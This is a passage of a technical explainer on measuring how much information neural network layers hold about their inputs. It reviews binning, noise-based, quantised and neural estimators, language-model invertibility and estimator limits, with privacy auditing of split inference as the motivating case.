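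For continuous inputs, the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is infinite. Suppose X is a random number between 0 and 1, and T is half of X. Each further decimal place of T gives another ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of information about X, and T has infinitely many decimal places. Geiger (2020) reports in the review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that the mutual information is infinite for most common activation functions. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can give different inputs the same activation, but most networks that use it still give every item in a dataset its own activation.

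MINE or InfoNCE will still return a finite number for a layer whose true mutual information with its input is infinite. Any finite number is a valid lower bound in that case, so the estimate mostly reflects how fine a difference the critic can detect and, for InfoNCE, the ceiling of ln K.

### The fitting-and-compression dispute

This problem undermined a well-known claim about how networks learn. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby trained a small tanh network on 4,096 patterns of 12 bits, each with a yes-or-no label. Throughout training, they sorted each neuron's output into 30 bins and estimated how much information each layer held about the input and the label. They reported a short fitting phase, in which layers gained information about the label, and a long compression phase, in which layers lost information about the input. They argued that compression is why networks do well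 on new data.

In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied that the compression came from tanh. As weights grow, tanh pushes outputs towards −1 and 1, so they fall into a few bins. The same network with ReLU neurons learned the task about as well but showed no compression. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck* that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded on the public review site OpenReview by accusing their critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression phase.

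Goldfeld and colleagues then pointed out that the true I(X;T) could not have changed in either set of experiments, because the networks were deterministic. When they made the bins smaller, the curves flattened at ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats. The binned estimates had changed because training clustered the activations of inputs with the same label, so more of them fell into the same bin.

They also tested whether the network needed compression to do well on new data. They added a little noise inside the same tanh network, which made I(X;T) finite, and I(X;T) fell as clusters formed. When they trained the network with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which limits how far they can stretch the data, the clusters and the compression both disappeared. Accuracy on new data was 98%, against 97% without the penalty. Geiger's review covers 20 studies of this kind, of which six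 saw compression, five did not and nine had mixed results. Geiger argues that studies with different estimators do not really contradict one another, because they measure different things under the same name.

### Binning

Binning does not change the network. The auditor runs it, sorts each neuron's output into m bins, and computes the entropy of the resulting pattern. This takes little compute, but the choice of bins largely determines the estimate. In the one-neuron example at a weight of 1, 30 bins give 1.04 nats and 1,000 bins give 1.39.

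The score is also limited by the number of neurons. With m bins per neuron, a layer of d neurons has m^d possible patterns, so its score can't exceed d ln m. Two neurons with 30 bins each can score at most 6.8 nats, which is less than the 8.3 nats in the 4,096 input patterns. In a wide layer, even coarse bins can give almost every input its own pattern. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron on a network that reads handwritten digits, and nearly all of the 10,000 test images still got their own pattern, so every layer scored about 9.21 nats (ln 10,000) throughout training.

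Binned estimates can also violate the data processing inequality. Geiger describes a network where a two-neuron layer feeds a 12-neuron layer. The binned estimate was higher for the 12-neuron layer throughout training, as if the network had created information. The inequality itself still holds. The 12 neurons receive the exact outputs of the two before them, but the binned estimate for the earlier layer leaves out most of that detail. A server in split inference also receives the exact outputs, so a binned estimate can be far below what its staff could learn.

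### Noise added only for measurement

An auditor can instead add random noise to the recorded activations and measure I(X; T + noise). The simplest case is one coordinate with a standard Gaussian distribution plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

I = ½ ln(1 + 1/σ²)

With noise of standard deviation σ = 1, each coordinate carries 0.35 nats of information about the input, and with σ = 0.1 it carries 2.31. A layer with 100 such independent coordinates carries 35 nats with the larger noise and 231 with the smaller, although the network and its inputs are the same. Each further tenfold cut in the noise adds about 230 nats, and no value of σ is the correct one. Sampling could not confirm 231 nats anyway, because a reliable lower bound that large would need an impossible number of samples.

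The scale of the layer is also arbitrary. Multiplying all the outputs of a ReLU layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network computing exactly the same function, but with σ fixed at 1, the measured information in the 100 coordinates rises from 35 to 231 nats.

Changing the amount of noise can reverse a trend. In the one-neuron example, as the weight grows from 0.3 to 5, the information falls from 1.39 to 0.56 nats with noise of 0.01 but rises from under 0.3 to about 0.5 nats with noise of 0.5. The larger noise blurs the individual inputs from the start, so only the growing gap between the two classes matters. Goldfeld and colleagues found both patterns in their trained neuron.

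Too much noise can produce impossible estimates. Geiger cites a study of a digit classifier that was right 96.93% of the time, for which a noise-based method estimated that the layer held about 1 bit of information about the label. By Fano's inequality, a classifier can only be that accurate on ten equally common digits if the layer holds at least 3 bits. The estimate was for a copy of the layer with heavy noise added, which the classifier never used.

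### Noise built into the network

Goldfeld and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to the output of every hidden neuron, during training and afterwards, so later layers receive the noisy values. I(X;T) is then a finite property of the network itself that depends on the weights, and the data processing inequality holds from layer to layer.

Because the noise has a known form, they don't need a critic. They write the mutual information as the spread of the noisy activations overall minus their spread for a fixed input:

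I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X)

Here h is the continuous version of entropy. The estimate of h(T) comes from running many inputs through the network, placing a narrow Gaussian of width β on each noise-free activation, and computing the entropy of the resulting mixture. The estimate of h(T|X) comes from the same procedure with a single input run many times.

The method loses some accuracy. Their digit classifier made about 50 mistakes without noise, 51 with β = 0.1, 86 with β = 0.2 and 2,200 with β = 0.5. The number of samples required also grows exponentially with the width of the layer. For a network whose widest hidden layer had ten neurons, they needed 4 billion samples under their theorem to guarantee an estimation error below about 0.8 nats. They used 4 million and checked that adding more did not change the results.

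In split inference, if the clinic's computer adds the noise before it sends the activations, the server's staff see only T + noise, and the measured mutual information limits what they can learn from it. The Gaussian formula then gives an upper limit without any estimation. Among all distributions with a given variance s², a Gaussian carries the most information through Gaussian noise, so a coordinate can carry at most ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²) nats, and correlations between coordinates can only lower the total. If the auditor adds noise only to a copy and the server receives the clean activations, this limit does not apply to what the staff can learn.

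### Dropout

Many networks already contain randomness from dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (Adilova, Geiger and Fischer, 2023) proves that this randomness does not make I(X;T) finite for a continuous input, except when dropout cuts the layer off from the input completely. Suppose a layer has ten neurons and keeps each with probability 0.8. About 11% of the time it keeps them all, and the activation then carries infinite information about the input, so the average over all cases is also infinite. Not knowing which neurons were off reduces this average by at most 10 ln 2 nats, so I(X;T) is still infinite.

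Gaussian dropout multiplies each output by a random factor that averages 1. Adilova and colleagues prove that I(X;T) is then finite under mild conditions. For example, the inputs must be bounded, and the outputs must not cluster too tightly around zero, where multiplying by a random factor adds almost no noise. Because the noise grows with the output, multiplying the whole layer by 10 leaves the measurement unchanged. The auditor still has to choose the variance of the random factor.

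They applied their estimator to three image classifiers and saw I(X;T) fall during training, while binned estimates for the same networks showed no fall. Their estimates of I(X;T) were often orders of magnitude above the information about the label, so they doubted that compression explains good performance. Developers usually switch dropout off after training, so these estimates do not apply to what a deployed network sends to a server.

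### Exact counting in quantised networks

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of possible activations. At 32 bits per number, there are far too many for this limit to help with measurement, except in saturated cases such as the neuron with a weight of 5. Lorenzen and colleagues therefore restrict each neuron to 256 values, or 8 bits, while the network trains. They can then count how often each activation occurs and compute I(X;T) for the dataset exactly.

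This differs from binning because the network never has access to the discarded detail. If two inputs get the same activation, later layers can't tell them apart. Many phones run networks in this form to save memory, so the figure describes the network they actually use.

On the 4,096 patterns, Lorenzen and colleagues found compression in the last hidden layer of the tanh network and in none of the hidden layers of the ReLU network, which largely supported Saxe's position. But exact counting is only informative for very narrow layers. On handwritten digits, they had to narrow the network to two neurons, which limited its accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks got above 95%, but even at 8 bits, nearly every image had its own activation in every layer except the last. At 4 bits, more layers of the small network lost information, and it fitted the data less well.

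### Compression to a low-dimensional code

Most estimators fail on layers with thousands of neurons. In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) therefore compress the input and the activation into a few numbers each, then estimate the mutual information between the compressed versions. They compress images with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes data through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. The method works when the data depends on only a few factors. For example, photographs of one object from different angles depend mostly on the position of the camera.

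The mutual information stays infinite after compression, because an exact code of an exact activation still reveals everything, so the method also uses Gaussian dropout. In tests on synthetic pictures of rectangles and blurred spots, where the correct answer was known, the best estimator worked well on the codes, while all four classical estimators tested failed on the uncompressed pictures. A digit classifier, measured with codes of four numbers each, showed no clear compression phase.

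By the data processing inequality, the estimate for the codes can only understate the information in the full layer. Butakov and colleagues prove that, however much information there is, the best linear code, judged by how closely it rebuilds the data, can lose all of it. Such a code keeps whatever varies most in the data. A patient's faint handwritten name on an X-ray may account for very little of the variation between pixels, and a code that drops the name would produce a reassuringly low estimate.

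### Limiting the observer

All the remedies so far blur or shorten the activation. In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed limiting the person who reads it. Their measure, called usable information or V-information, starts from a set V of decoders that the observer can use, such as all linear models. It is the improvement in the observer's best predictions on seeing T:

I_V(T→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|T)

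H_V(X|T) is the lowest average of −ln q(x|t) that any decoder q in V achieves, and H_V(X) is the lowest average for decoders in V that ignore t. If V contains every possible decoder, H_V(X) − H_V(X|T) is ordinary mutual information. This difference closely resembles the Barber–Agakov bound, except that it treats the decoder's limits as part of the definition rather than as a source of error.

Suppose a layer has two independent neurons, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a secret is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The layer determines the secret, so the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A linear rule can guess the secret correctly in three of the four cases, for example by answering 1 whenever at least one neuron is 1. But usable information depends on the probabilities a decoder assigns, and the best logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of the two neurons into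 a probability, assigns probability 1/2 to each value of the secret in every case. The usable information is therefore 0 for an observer limited to such models. If the next layer computes whether the two neurons differ, usable information rises to 0.69 nats, so it does not obey the data processing inequality.

This measure can be finite and informative for a deterministic network, provided that V limits how sharp a decoder's predictions can be when X is continuous. It also changes with training, because training makes some facts easier to read out. However, a low score for linear models does not show that an observer with a better decoder, such as a large neural network, would also fail to read out those facts.

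### Language models keep the whole prompt

A language model's input is a prompt, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. There are finitely many prompts of a given maximum length, so I(X;T) is finite. Its value depends partly on whether different prompts ever produce the same activation. Many researchers assumed that some did, because several components of a transformer, the standard design for language models, can each map different inputs to the same output when taken alone.

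Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that collisions almost never happen. They consider the final layer's activation at the last token and show that, with probability one over the random starting weights, every prompt gets a different one. The proof has three steps:

1. Take two prompts and treat the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
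2. Find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If they differ at the fifth token, for example, an attention head can copy information about that token to the last position. The distance is therefore not zero everywhere, and random starting weights almost surely avoid the set where it is zero.
3. Show that training can't move the weights into that set. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of possible weights, but it cannot flatten a region with volume into a set without any.

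The theorem requires smooth activation functions such as GELU or tanh, which excludes plain ReLU. It also assumes starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution and a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Developers usually train with more elaborate methods, such as Adam, which the theorem as stated does not cover. Someone could also force a collision, for instance by giving two words identical entries in the model's vocabulary table.

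For trained models, the direct evidence comes from a search for collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no matching pairs. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, extended each with every word in the vocabulary, and compared the results, more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no matches.

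Different prompts produce different final activations, and the model computes those from the activations at any earlier layer, so the prompts must also produce different activations at every earlier layer. The mutual information I(X;T) between the prompt X and a layer's full set of activations T therefore equals the prompt's entropy H(X) at every layer, whether or not the model has been trained. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, ten tokens chosen at random have an entropy of 104 nats, all of which every layer preserves. Ordinary sentences have less entropy, but every layer still preserves all of it.

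Equal information doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the prompt in practice, so Nikolaou and colleagues built SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers it. SIPIT needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so SIPIT tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first activation, then keeps that token and moves on to the second. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. It still works on noisy activations if the error is less than half the smallest distance between any two candidates' activations.

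SIPIT recovered every token in a test on the small version of GPT-2, using 100 prompts of 20 tokens, a tenth of them random strings. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, while trying candidates in random order took over an hour. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from each of two larger models whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits, after trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average. Recovering a prompt from the last token's activation alone is possible in principle, but the paper leaves an efficient method to future work.

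All of this concerns input leakage. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument was about training data. They argue that stored activations are different, and that companies should protect them as they would the user's text.

### Reading training as lossy compression

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that language models learn by discarding information. They measure a heavily rounded version of each layer. After scaling every activation to length 1 to keep only its direction, they compare it with 100 random directions and turn the similarities into 100 probabilities that add up to one. They average these probabilities over many tokens and compute the entropy of the result. They repeat this for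 each value of X, and the average drop in entropy is their estimate of the mutual information.

Their X is also much shorter than a whole prompt. It is usually the current token, sometimes with the one to three tokens before it, because longer sequences appear too rarely in a sample to give reliable averages. With 100 reference directions, the entropy can't exceed ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The highest value any of their models reached for single tokens was about 0.7 nats, 15% of that limit. A random token from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 10.4 nats of entropy.

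During training, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2 at first gained information about both the input and the text that followed. It then slowly lost information about the current token, while its information about what came next held steady. A 1-billion-parameter version did not show this second phase. Across 47 models, those that kept more information about the following text per unit of information about the input did better on a set of standard tests, with a correlation of 0.52.

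These results are compatible with the theorem, because activations for different prompts can remain distinct even when they move so close together that a coarse measurement no longer separates them. Conklin and colleagues state that their figures hold only for the sample of text they used and are meant for comparing models. When they halved the number of reference directions, the values changed but the two phases remained. That supports their account of how training reorganises a model's activations, but it does not mean that someone who obtains those activations would be unable to recover the prompt.

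### What a layer measurement must state

A figure such as "35 nats in layer 6" means little alone. To make it interpretable, an auditor has to state:

1. What X is: a scan, a whole prompt or a single token, and whether it comes from a continuous population or a fixed dataset. For a dataset of N items, the figure can't exceed ln N.
2. Which activations T includes. The last token's activation and the activations at all positions can differ greatly in how easily someone can read them.
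3. Where the noise or rounding comes from, and whether it is present when the network is in use. If an attacker would see the clean activations, the figure does not limit what they can learn.
4. The size of the noise or bins relative to the spread of the activations, with results for several sizes. If the ranking of layers changes with the noise level, the ranking is not a property of the network.
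5. Any compression applied before the estimate, and the set of decoders if the figure is usable information.
6. The estimator, the number of samples and whether the figure is a lower bound, an upper bound or neither.
7. The result for the same network with random weights. If training makes no difference, the measurement has probably hit its ceiling.

For the clinic's layer, a complete statement might be "The server receives at most 35 nats of information about each scan, because our device scales each of the 100 outputs to a variance of 1 and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 before sending them." This limit comes from the formula for Gaussian noise and holds for any estimator and any attacker. However, 35 nats is still enough to identify one scan among more than a thousand trillion.

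## How the estimates fail when the information is large

The bounds behind MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE hold for exact averages, but an auditor can only average over a sample. This already causes problems in the copy example, where the true value is 5.55 nats. The 100 coordinates in the clinic's layer can carry 35 or 231 nats, depending on the noise. At that size the estimates fail in several ways, and fixing one often makes another worse.

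### Variance in MINE and NWJ

MINE and NWJ both need the average of e^c over shuffled pairs. A good critic gives very high scores to pairs that look true, and such pairs are rare among shuffled ones. Suppose an auditor uses NWJ with its ideal critic on the copy example and draws 32 shuffled pairs. In the 88% of cases where no pair has equal symbols, the subtracted term is 0 and the estimate is 6.55 nats, one nat too high. In another 11%, exactly one pair matches, the subtracted term is 256/32 = 8, and the estimate is −1.45. Over many batches the estimates average 5.55, the true value, but no single batch comes close to it.

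MINE has the same problem. With one match, its ideal critic gives 5.55 − ln 8 = 3.47 nats. With no match, a critic that scores equal symbols at 10 and different ones at 0 gives 10 nats, which is its arbitrary score for equal symbols. The estimate is too high because the sample lacks the matching pairs that would have lowered it. Held-out data doesn't fix this, since the critic hasn't memorised anything.

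Song and Ermon prove that the problem grows exponentially with the mutual information. Let r be the density ratio, which is what the ideal critic learns. Its variance over shuffled pairs is

Var_shuf[r] = E_shuf[r²] − 1 = E_true[r] − 1 ≥ e^I − 1

The average of r over shuffled pairs is always 1, hence the −1. Weighting shuffled pairs by r turns them into true pairs, so the average of r² over shuffled pairs equals the average of r over true ones. That average is at least e raised to the average of ln r, and the average of ln r is the mutual information. Averaging over n independent shuffled pairs divides the variance by n, so

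Var(NWJ) ≥ (e^I − 1) / n

For MINE the result is asymptotic: as n grows, n times the variance approaches a value of at least e^I − 1.

With 10 nats and 10,000 shuffled pairs, the standard deviation of NWJ is at least 1.5 nats. For the Gaussian example with 20 coordinates and 16.6 nats, it is at least 40 nats, and lowering this minimum to 1 nat would take 16 million pairs. The actual standard deviation can be much larger than the minimum. For Gaussian variables, E_shuf[r²] is exactly e^{2I}, so at 10 nats with 10,000 pairs the standard deviation is about 220 nats. Nearly all of it comes from pairs so rare that the auditor will probably never draw one, so repeated estimates can look fairly steady and still be wrong.

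A less accurate critic can give an estimate with lower variance, but the bound is looser. Song and Ermon tested the NWJ estimator on 20-dimensional Gaussian data, raising the true information in steps of 2 nats. The variance of the estimate grew exponentially, as the theorem predicts.

### The InfoNCE ceiling

InfoNCE has low variance, but it cannot exceed ln K, where K is the batch size. With a batch of 1,024, it can return at most 6.93 nats, even for a layer that carries 231 nats. Reaching 16.6 nats would take a batch of at least 16 million, and the critic would have to compute about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ scores. Even a separable critic would need a dot product for each score.

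The ceiling is easy to miss because repeated runs agree closely when they all hit it. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested InfoNCE on Gaussian data with 16, 32, 64 and 128 nats of mutual information. The InfoNCE estimates averaged 6.24 nats, or ln 512, at all four values, and the variance across ten runs was below 10⁻⁸.

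### A limit on every guaranteed lower bound

One might hope that a cleverer bound would avoid both problems. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that none can. Take any method that turns N samples into a number and that, whatever the data distribution, stays at or below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. Then for N of 50 or more, the method returns at most

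2 ln N + 5

nats at least 96% of the time. With 10,000 scans the limit is 23.4 nats.

The proof compares the real data distribution with a decoy that an auditor couldn't tell apart from it. Suppose the auditor has 10,000 scans, all different. They may come from an endless variety of possible scans, but a sample from a population of 7 billion would almost certainly contain no repeats either. In that smaller population, the entropy of X, and so I(X;T), is at most 22.7 nats. A method that reliably avoids overestimating I(X;T) for either population therefore can't report more than 22.7 nats for this sample. McAllester and Stratos build such a decoy for any distribution by keeping the most common values as they are and spreading the remaining probability evenly over a limited number of others. The factor of 2 arises because N samples contain about N²/2 pairs, and a repeat in any pair would suggest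 that the population is small.

A related theorem covers methods that compare true pairs with N independent shuffled ones. Such a method cannot reliably report more than ln N, even if it knows the distribution of true pairs exactly. In the decoy world, each shuffled pair has a 1/N chance of being replaced by a true pair. No pair is then more than N times as common among true pairs as among shuffled ones, so the KL divergence between them is at most ln N. But a sample of N shuffled pairs has at least a one-in-four chance of containing no replacements, in which case it looks exactly like a sample from the real world. A method that overstates the KL divergence at most 1% of the time in the decoy world can therefore exceed ln N at most 4% of the time in the real one.

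Under the ln N limit, guaranteeing the Gaussian's 16.6 nats takes at least 16 million shuffled pairs. The looser limit of 2 ln N + 5 would permit that guarantee from a few hundred samples, but no known method achieves it. Under the looser limit, the clinic's 35-nat layer needs at least 3.3 million scans, and its 231-nat layer needs about 10⁴⁹.

These limits apply to methods that assume nothing about the data. An auditor who knows that the activations and noise are Gaussian can compute 231 nats from a formula. The limits also do not affect the clinic's upper limit of 35 nats, which follows from noise that the clinic adds itself.

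The theorem also contradicts the original MINE paper, in which Belghazi and colleagues stated that the number of samples MINE needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to a misuse of Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how quickly an average of bounded quantities converges to its expected value. The proof used the range of the critic's scores, but the quantity being averaged was e raised to those scores. With the error corrected, the number of samples grows exponentially with the range of the scores.

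### Weak and overfitted critics

A critic must learn from examples alone which features of x go with which features of t. With 50,000 pixels in an X-ray, this may be hard even when the shared information is small. If a layer preserves a patient's handwritten name from one corner of the image, that information raises the estimate only after the critic has learned to find the handwriting and compare it with t. An auditor who sees a low estimate can't tell whether the layer holds little information or the critic failed to find it.

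Overfitting pushes the other way. McAllester and Stratos consider a critic that gives every true pair in the sample a score of F and every sampled shuffled pair a score of 0. The Donsker–Varadhan estimate is then F, and F can be any number at all. But the sample could easily have missed a kind of shuffled pair that occurs one time in N and that the critic would also score at F. Allowing for such pairs lowers the defensible value to

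F − ln(e^F / N) = ln N

Held-out pairs remove the inflation that comes from memorising but not this risk, because a held-out sample can miss the rare pairs too.

### Self-consistency tests

Nobody knows the true mutual information for real images, so Song and Ermon test estimators against properties that any correct answer must have:

- Independence: the estimate should be zero when X and T are unrelated.
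- Data processing: computing something from T should not raise the estimate, and adding the result to T should leave it unchanged.
- Additivity: two independent copies of the same problem, taken together, should give twice the estimate.

The tests covered InfoNCE, MINE, SMILE and a method that uses generative models, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). X was an image and T was the same image with the bottom rows hidden. The data-processing test used two copies of the image, and T contained the top rows of one copy and three fewer rows of the other. The shorter strip adds no information, so the estimate should be the same as for a single image. The additivity test used two unrelated images, for which the estimate should be twice as large as for one.

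All the methods except the generative one gave about zero for unrelated variables. InfoNCE and SMILE passed the data-processing test on both datasets, while MINE did badly on the digits and the generative method did badly on the photographs. The critic-based methods passed the additivity test only when T contained very few rows. With more rows, the ratio fell from 2 towards 1, so two images gave about the same estimate as one. We would expect this if the estimators had already reached their limit with the first image, although Song and Ermon suggest that their initialisation of the critics may also have contributed. The generative method was almost exactly right on this test.

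An auditor can run the additivity test on a real layer by pairing scans and pairing their activations. A ratio well below 2 shows that the estimate has saturated. A ratio of 2 is weaker evidence of accuracy, since an estimator that always returns half the true information would also pass.

### SMILE and its bias

SMILE clips the critic's scores to between −τ and τ in the second term of the Donsker–Varadhan bound, so no single shuffled pair can dominate the average. The variance then has an upper bound that depends on τ and the sample size but doesn't grow with the mutual information. On 20-dimensional test data, SMILE's variance was up to nearly a hundred times smaller than NWJ's, with similar bias.

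In the copy example, clipping reduces variance but adds bias. With the ideal critic and no clipping, e^c has a variance of 255 over shuffled pairs. Clipping at τ = 5 lowers the variance to 86 but raises the estimate from 5.55 to 6.08 nats. Clipping at τ = 1 lowers the variance to 0.02 but raises the estimate to 6.52. The bias also grows with the information. For a copied symbol with a million equally likely values, the true mutual information is 13.8 nats, and SMILE with τ = 5 gives 18.8. With an ideal critic the excess is at most τ, but a trained critic adds its own scoring errors.

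### Estimators that give up the guarantee

Because McAllester and Stratos's theorem covers only guaranteed lower bounds, a method that promises less may get closer to the truth. They propose one themselves. It trains one model to predict x and another to predict x given t, and subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's:

I(X;T) ≈ (loss without t) − (loss with t)

Each loss is an ordinary average that converges quickly as N grows, and it can only overestimate the entropy it stands for. The difference between two losses can therefore be too high or too low.

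On Gaussian data with 128 coordinates and 106 nats of mutual information, this difference-of-entropies method gave 104 nats, even when the models assumed the wrong shape for the distribution. MINE gave 35, NWJ 50 and InfoNCE 4.85, which is ln 128. McAllester and Stratos tuned every method using the correct answer, so an auditor should expect worse results. They also estimated 120 bits between pairs of related news articles, and −2.4 bits for shuffled pairs, where the correct answer is zero. They argue that a guarantee is out of reach here because proving that news articles have high entropy would amount to proving that no model, however intelligent, could predict them much better than today's models do.

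Flow-based estimators use normalising flows, which are reversible neural networks that reshape a distribution. One flow reshapes x and another reshapes t until each follows a simple distribution. Because both flows are reversible, the mutual information stays the same. If the reshaped variables are jointly Gaussian, their correlations give the mutual information through the formula −½ ln(1 − ρ²). Otherwise, the estimate may be badly off. In Song and Ermon's tests, a flow-based generative method did best on Gaussian data but poorly after they cubed one of the two variables, even though cubing leaves the mutual information unchanged.

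Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi (2023), in *MINDE*, use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. A diffusion model works with copies of the data at many noise levels, from almost clean to pure noise. At each level a network learns the score, which is the direction in which a small step would raise the probability density fastest. (The scores that critics give to pairs are unrelated.) MINDE learns the score of noisy inputs twice, once with access to t and once without. If t says nothing about x, the two are the same. In the simplest version, where v is the variance of the added noise, the mutual information is

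I(X;T) = ½ ∫ E‖score with t − score without t‖² dv

For a Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.9, the average squared gap is 4.26 with no noise and 0.34 when the noise is as strong as the signal. Half the area under the curve of this gap against noise variance is 0.83 nats, the correct mutual information.

MINDE's formula has no average of exponentials and no list of K candidates, so its estimate has no ln K ceiling. For 20 independent pairs, the squared gaps between the two learned scores add up to 16.6 nats, and each pair contributes a modest, easily averaged amount. MINDE also passed all three self-consistency tests. But Franzese and colleagues state that it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Errors shared by both scores cancel; other errors can make the estimate too high or too low.

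*InfoBridge* (Kholkin, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) replaces the noise with Brownian bridges, which are random walks whose start and end are fixed in advance. It draws these paths from x to its true partner t and from x to a shuffled one. For each kind of pair, a network learns the drift, the average velocity needed to reach the end of the path given the starting point and the current position. The average squared gap between the two drifts, taken over the length of the path and divided by twice the variance rate of the walk, is exactly the mutual information. MINDE's formula leaves out a small remainder at the highest noise level, but InfoBridge's has no such remainder. Kholkin and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, which is right when the drifts are exact. Errors in the learned drifts enter the squared gap just as score errors do in MINDE, so InfoBridge is not a bound either. In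 their tests it matched existing methods on low-dimensional data and beat them on images, on the internal representations of a protein language model and on data with high mutual information.

Other recent methods also drop the guarantee. *MIST* (2025) trains a network on many datasets with known mutual information, so that it can estimate the mutual information of a new dataset and give a range of uncertainty. That range is probably less reliable the less the new data resemble the training examples. Eerikinharju, Tuononen and Hautamäki (2026) combine three separate Donsker–Varadhan estimates in *NMINE* and note that the result is no longer a bound.

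### The 2026 benchmark

Most tests of these estimators use correlated Gaussian variables, for which the mutual information depends only on correlations and is relatively easy to learn. Foresti and colleagues set out to build harder tests with known answers, including some with real images. One of their methods, which extends earlier work, pairs images by class:

1. Draw one of the ten digits at random.
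2. Pick two different images of that digit at random from MNIST, and call them X and T.
3. Repeat until there are 50,000 pairs.

The two images have only the digit in common, and anyone can read the digit from either image, so their mutual information equals the information in the digit, which is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Changing how the digits are sampled gives lower values, so the test can't go above 2.3 nats, and it tests little beyond the ability to classify images. Foresti and colleagues therefore added a version with continuous values. They sample two correlated numbers with known mutual information and use each to set the brightness of one of two unrelated images. As long as the brightness setting can be read off each image exactly, the images have the same mutual information as the numbers. This allowed them to test up to 5 nats.

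For CIFAR-10 photographs, they first used an image-recognition network to turn each picture into an embedding, a vector of 16 or 512 numbers, then paired the embeddings by class. They also made synthetic data by passing correlated Gaussians through learned flows that bend them into circles, crescents and S-shaped ribbons.

The comparison covers two nearest-neighbour methods, KSG and WKL, along with MINE, NWJ, InfoNCE and two versions of MINDE. Nearest-neighbour methods need no training, because they estimate the density around each point from the distance to its closest neighbours. The table gives average estimates, in nats, for Gaussian data with 100,000 training samples. Each coordinate adds 2 nats to the true mutual information.

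| Coordinates | True value | KSG | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | MINDE (conditional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.38 | 6.66 | 5.71 | 5.95 | 7.81 |
| 8 | 16 | 8.93 | 9.74 | 6.13 | 6.24 | 15.66 |
| 16 | 32 | 8.14 | 9.81 | 6.05 | 6.24 | 31.00 |
| 64 | 128 | 4.95 | 9.51 | 5.84 | 6.24 | 99.58 |

The nearest-neighbour methods, KSG and WKL, did best in one and two dimensions, where both came within 0.02 nats of the truth on this data, and they needed the least computation. Foresti and colleagues see little practical reason to use MINE or InfoNCE there. In 64 dimensions, KSG's estimate was lower than in four, while WKL's estimates averaged 61 nats with a standard deviation of 24 between runs. Eerikinharju and colleagues, by contrast, found their neural method more accurate than a KSG baseline on Gaussian data with one to eight dimensions. The two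 results don't necessarily conflict, because the second study estimated mutual information divided by entropy, so errors in the entropy estimate also count.

The critic-based methods did best on the high-dimensional embeddings with little shared information. On embeddings of 512 numbers sharing at most 2.3 nats, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE were all within 0.05 nats of the true value. The computations for both versions of MINDE became unstable and gave no result, and the nearest-neighbour methods did not finish in the time allowed. MINDE has to model all the variation in the data, whereas a critic can ignore most of it because it is unrelated to the link between the two embeddings.

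MINDE did best when there was a lot of information and plenty of data, estimating about 100 nats when the true value was 128. But with few samples it greatly overestimated. On Gaussian data with a true value of 8 nats, its average estimate was 360 nats with 100 samples, 29 with 1,000 and 8.1 with 10,000. A likely reason is that a network with few examples can learn which exact x belongs to each t, so t appears to determine x almost perfectly. MINE underestimated at every sample size, giving between 6.2 and 6.8 nats. MINDE's other version, which models x and t jointly, could still overestimate with more data. On one skewed distribution with a true value of 128 nats, it gave 288 with 100,000 samples.

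The shape of the data also matters more for MINDE than the table suggests. When Foresti and colleagues turned the Gaussian coordinates into uniform ones, which does not change the mutual information, the estimate at 128 nats fell from about 100 to 50. MINDE also loses information because its noise levels start slightly above zero. For two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹, the true value is 10 nats, but only 5.8 nats remain if the lowest noise level has a variance of 0.00001. Starting at a lower noise level recovers more, but needs more samples.

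Foresti and colleagues found that each of the three families of estimators beat the others in some cases, and they conclude that none is always best. Among the coauthors, Franzese and Michiardi developed MINDE and Butakov worked on InfoBridge, which makes the poor results for diffusion models more credible. The finding is a problem for an auditor because the best method depends on how much information the layer holds, which is what the auditor is trying to find out.

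### Large information and high dimension

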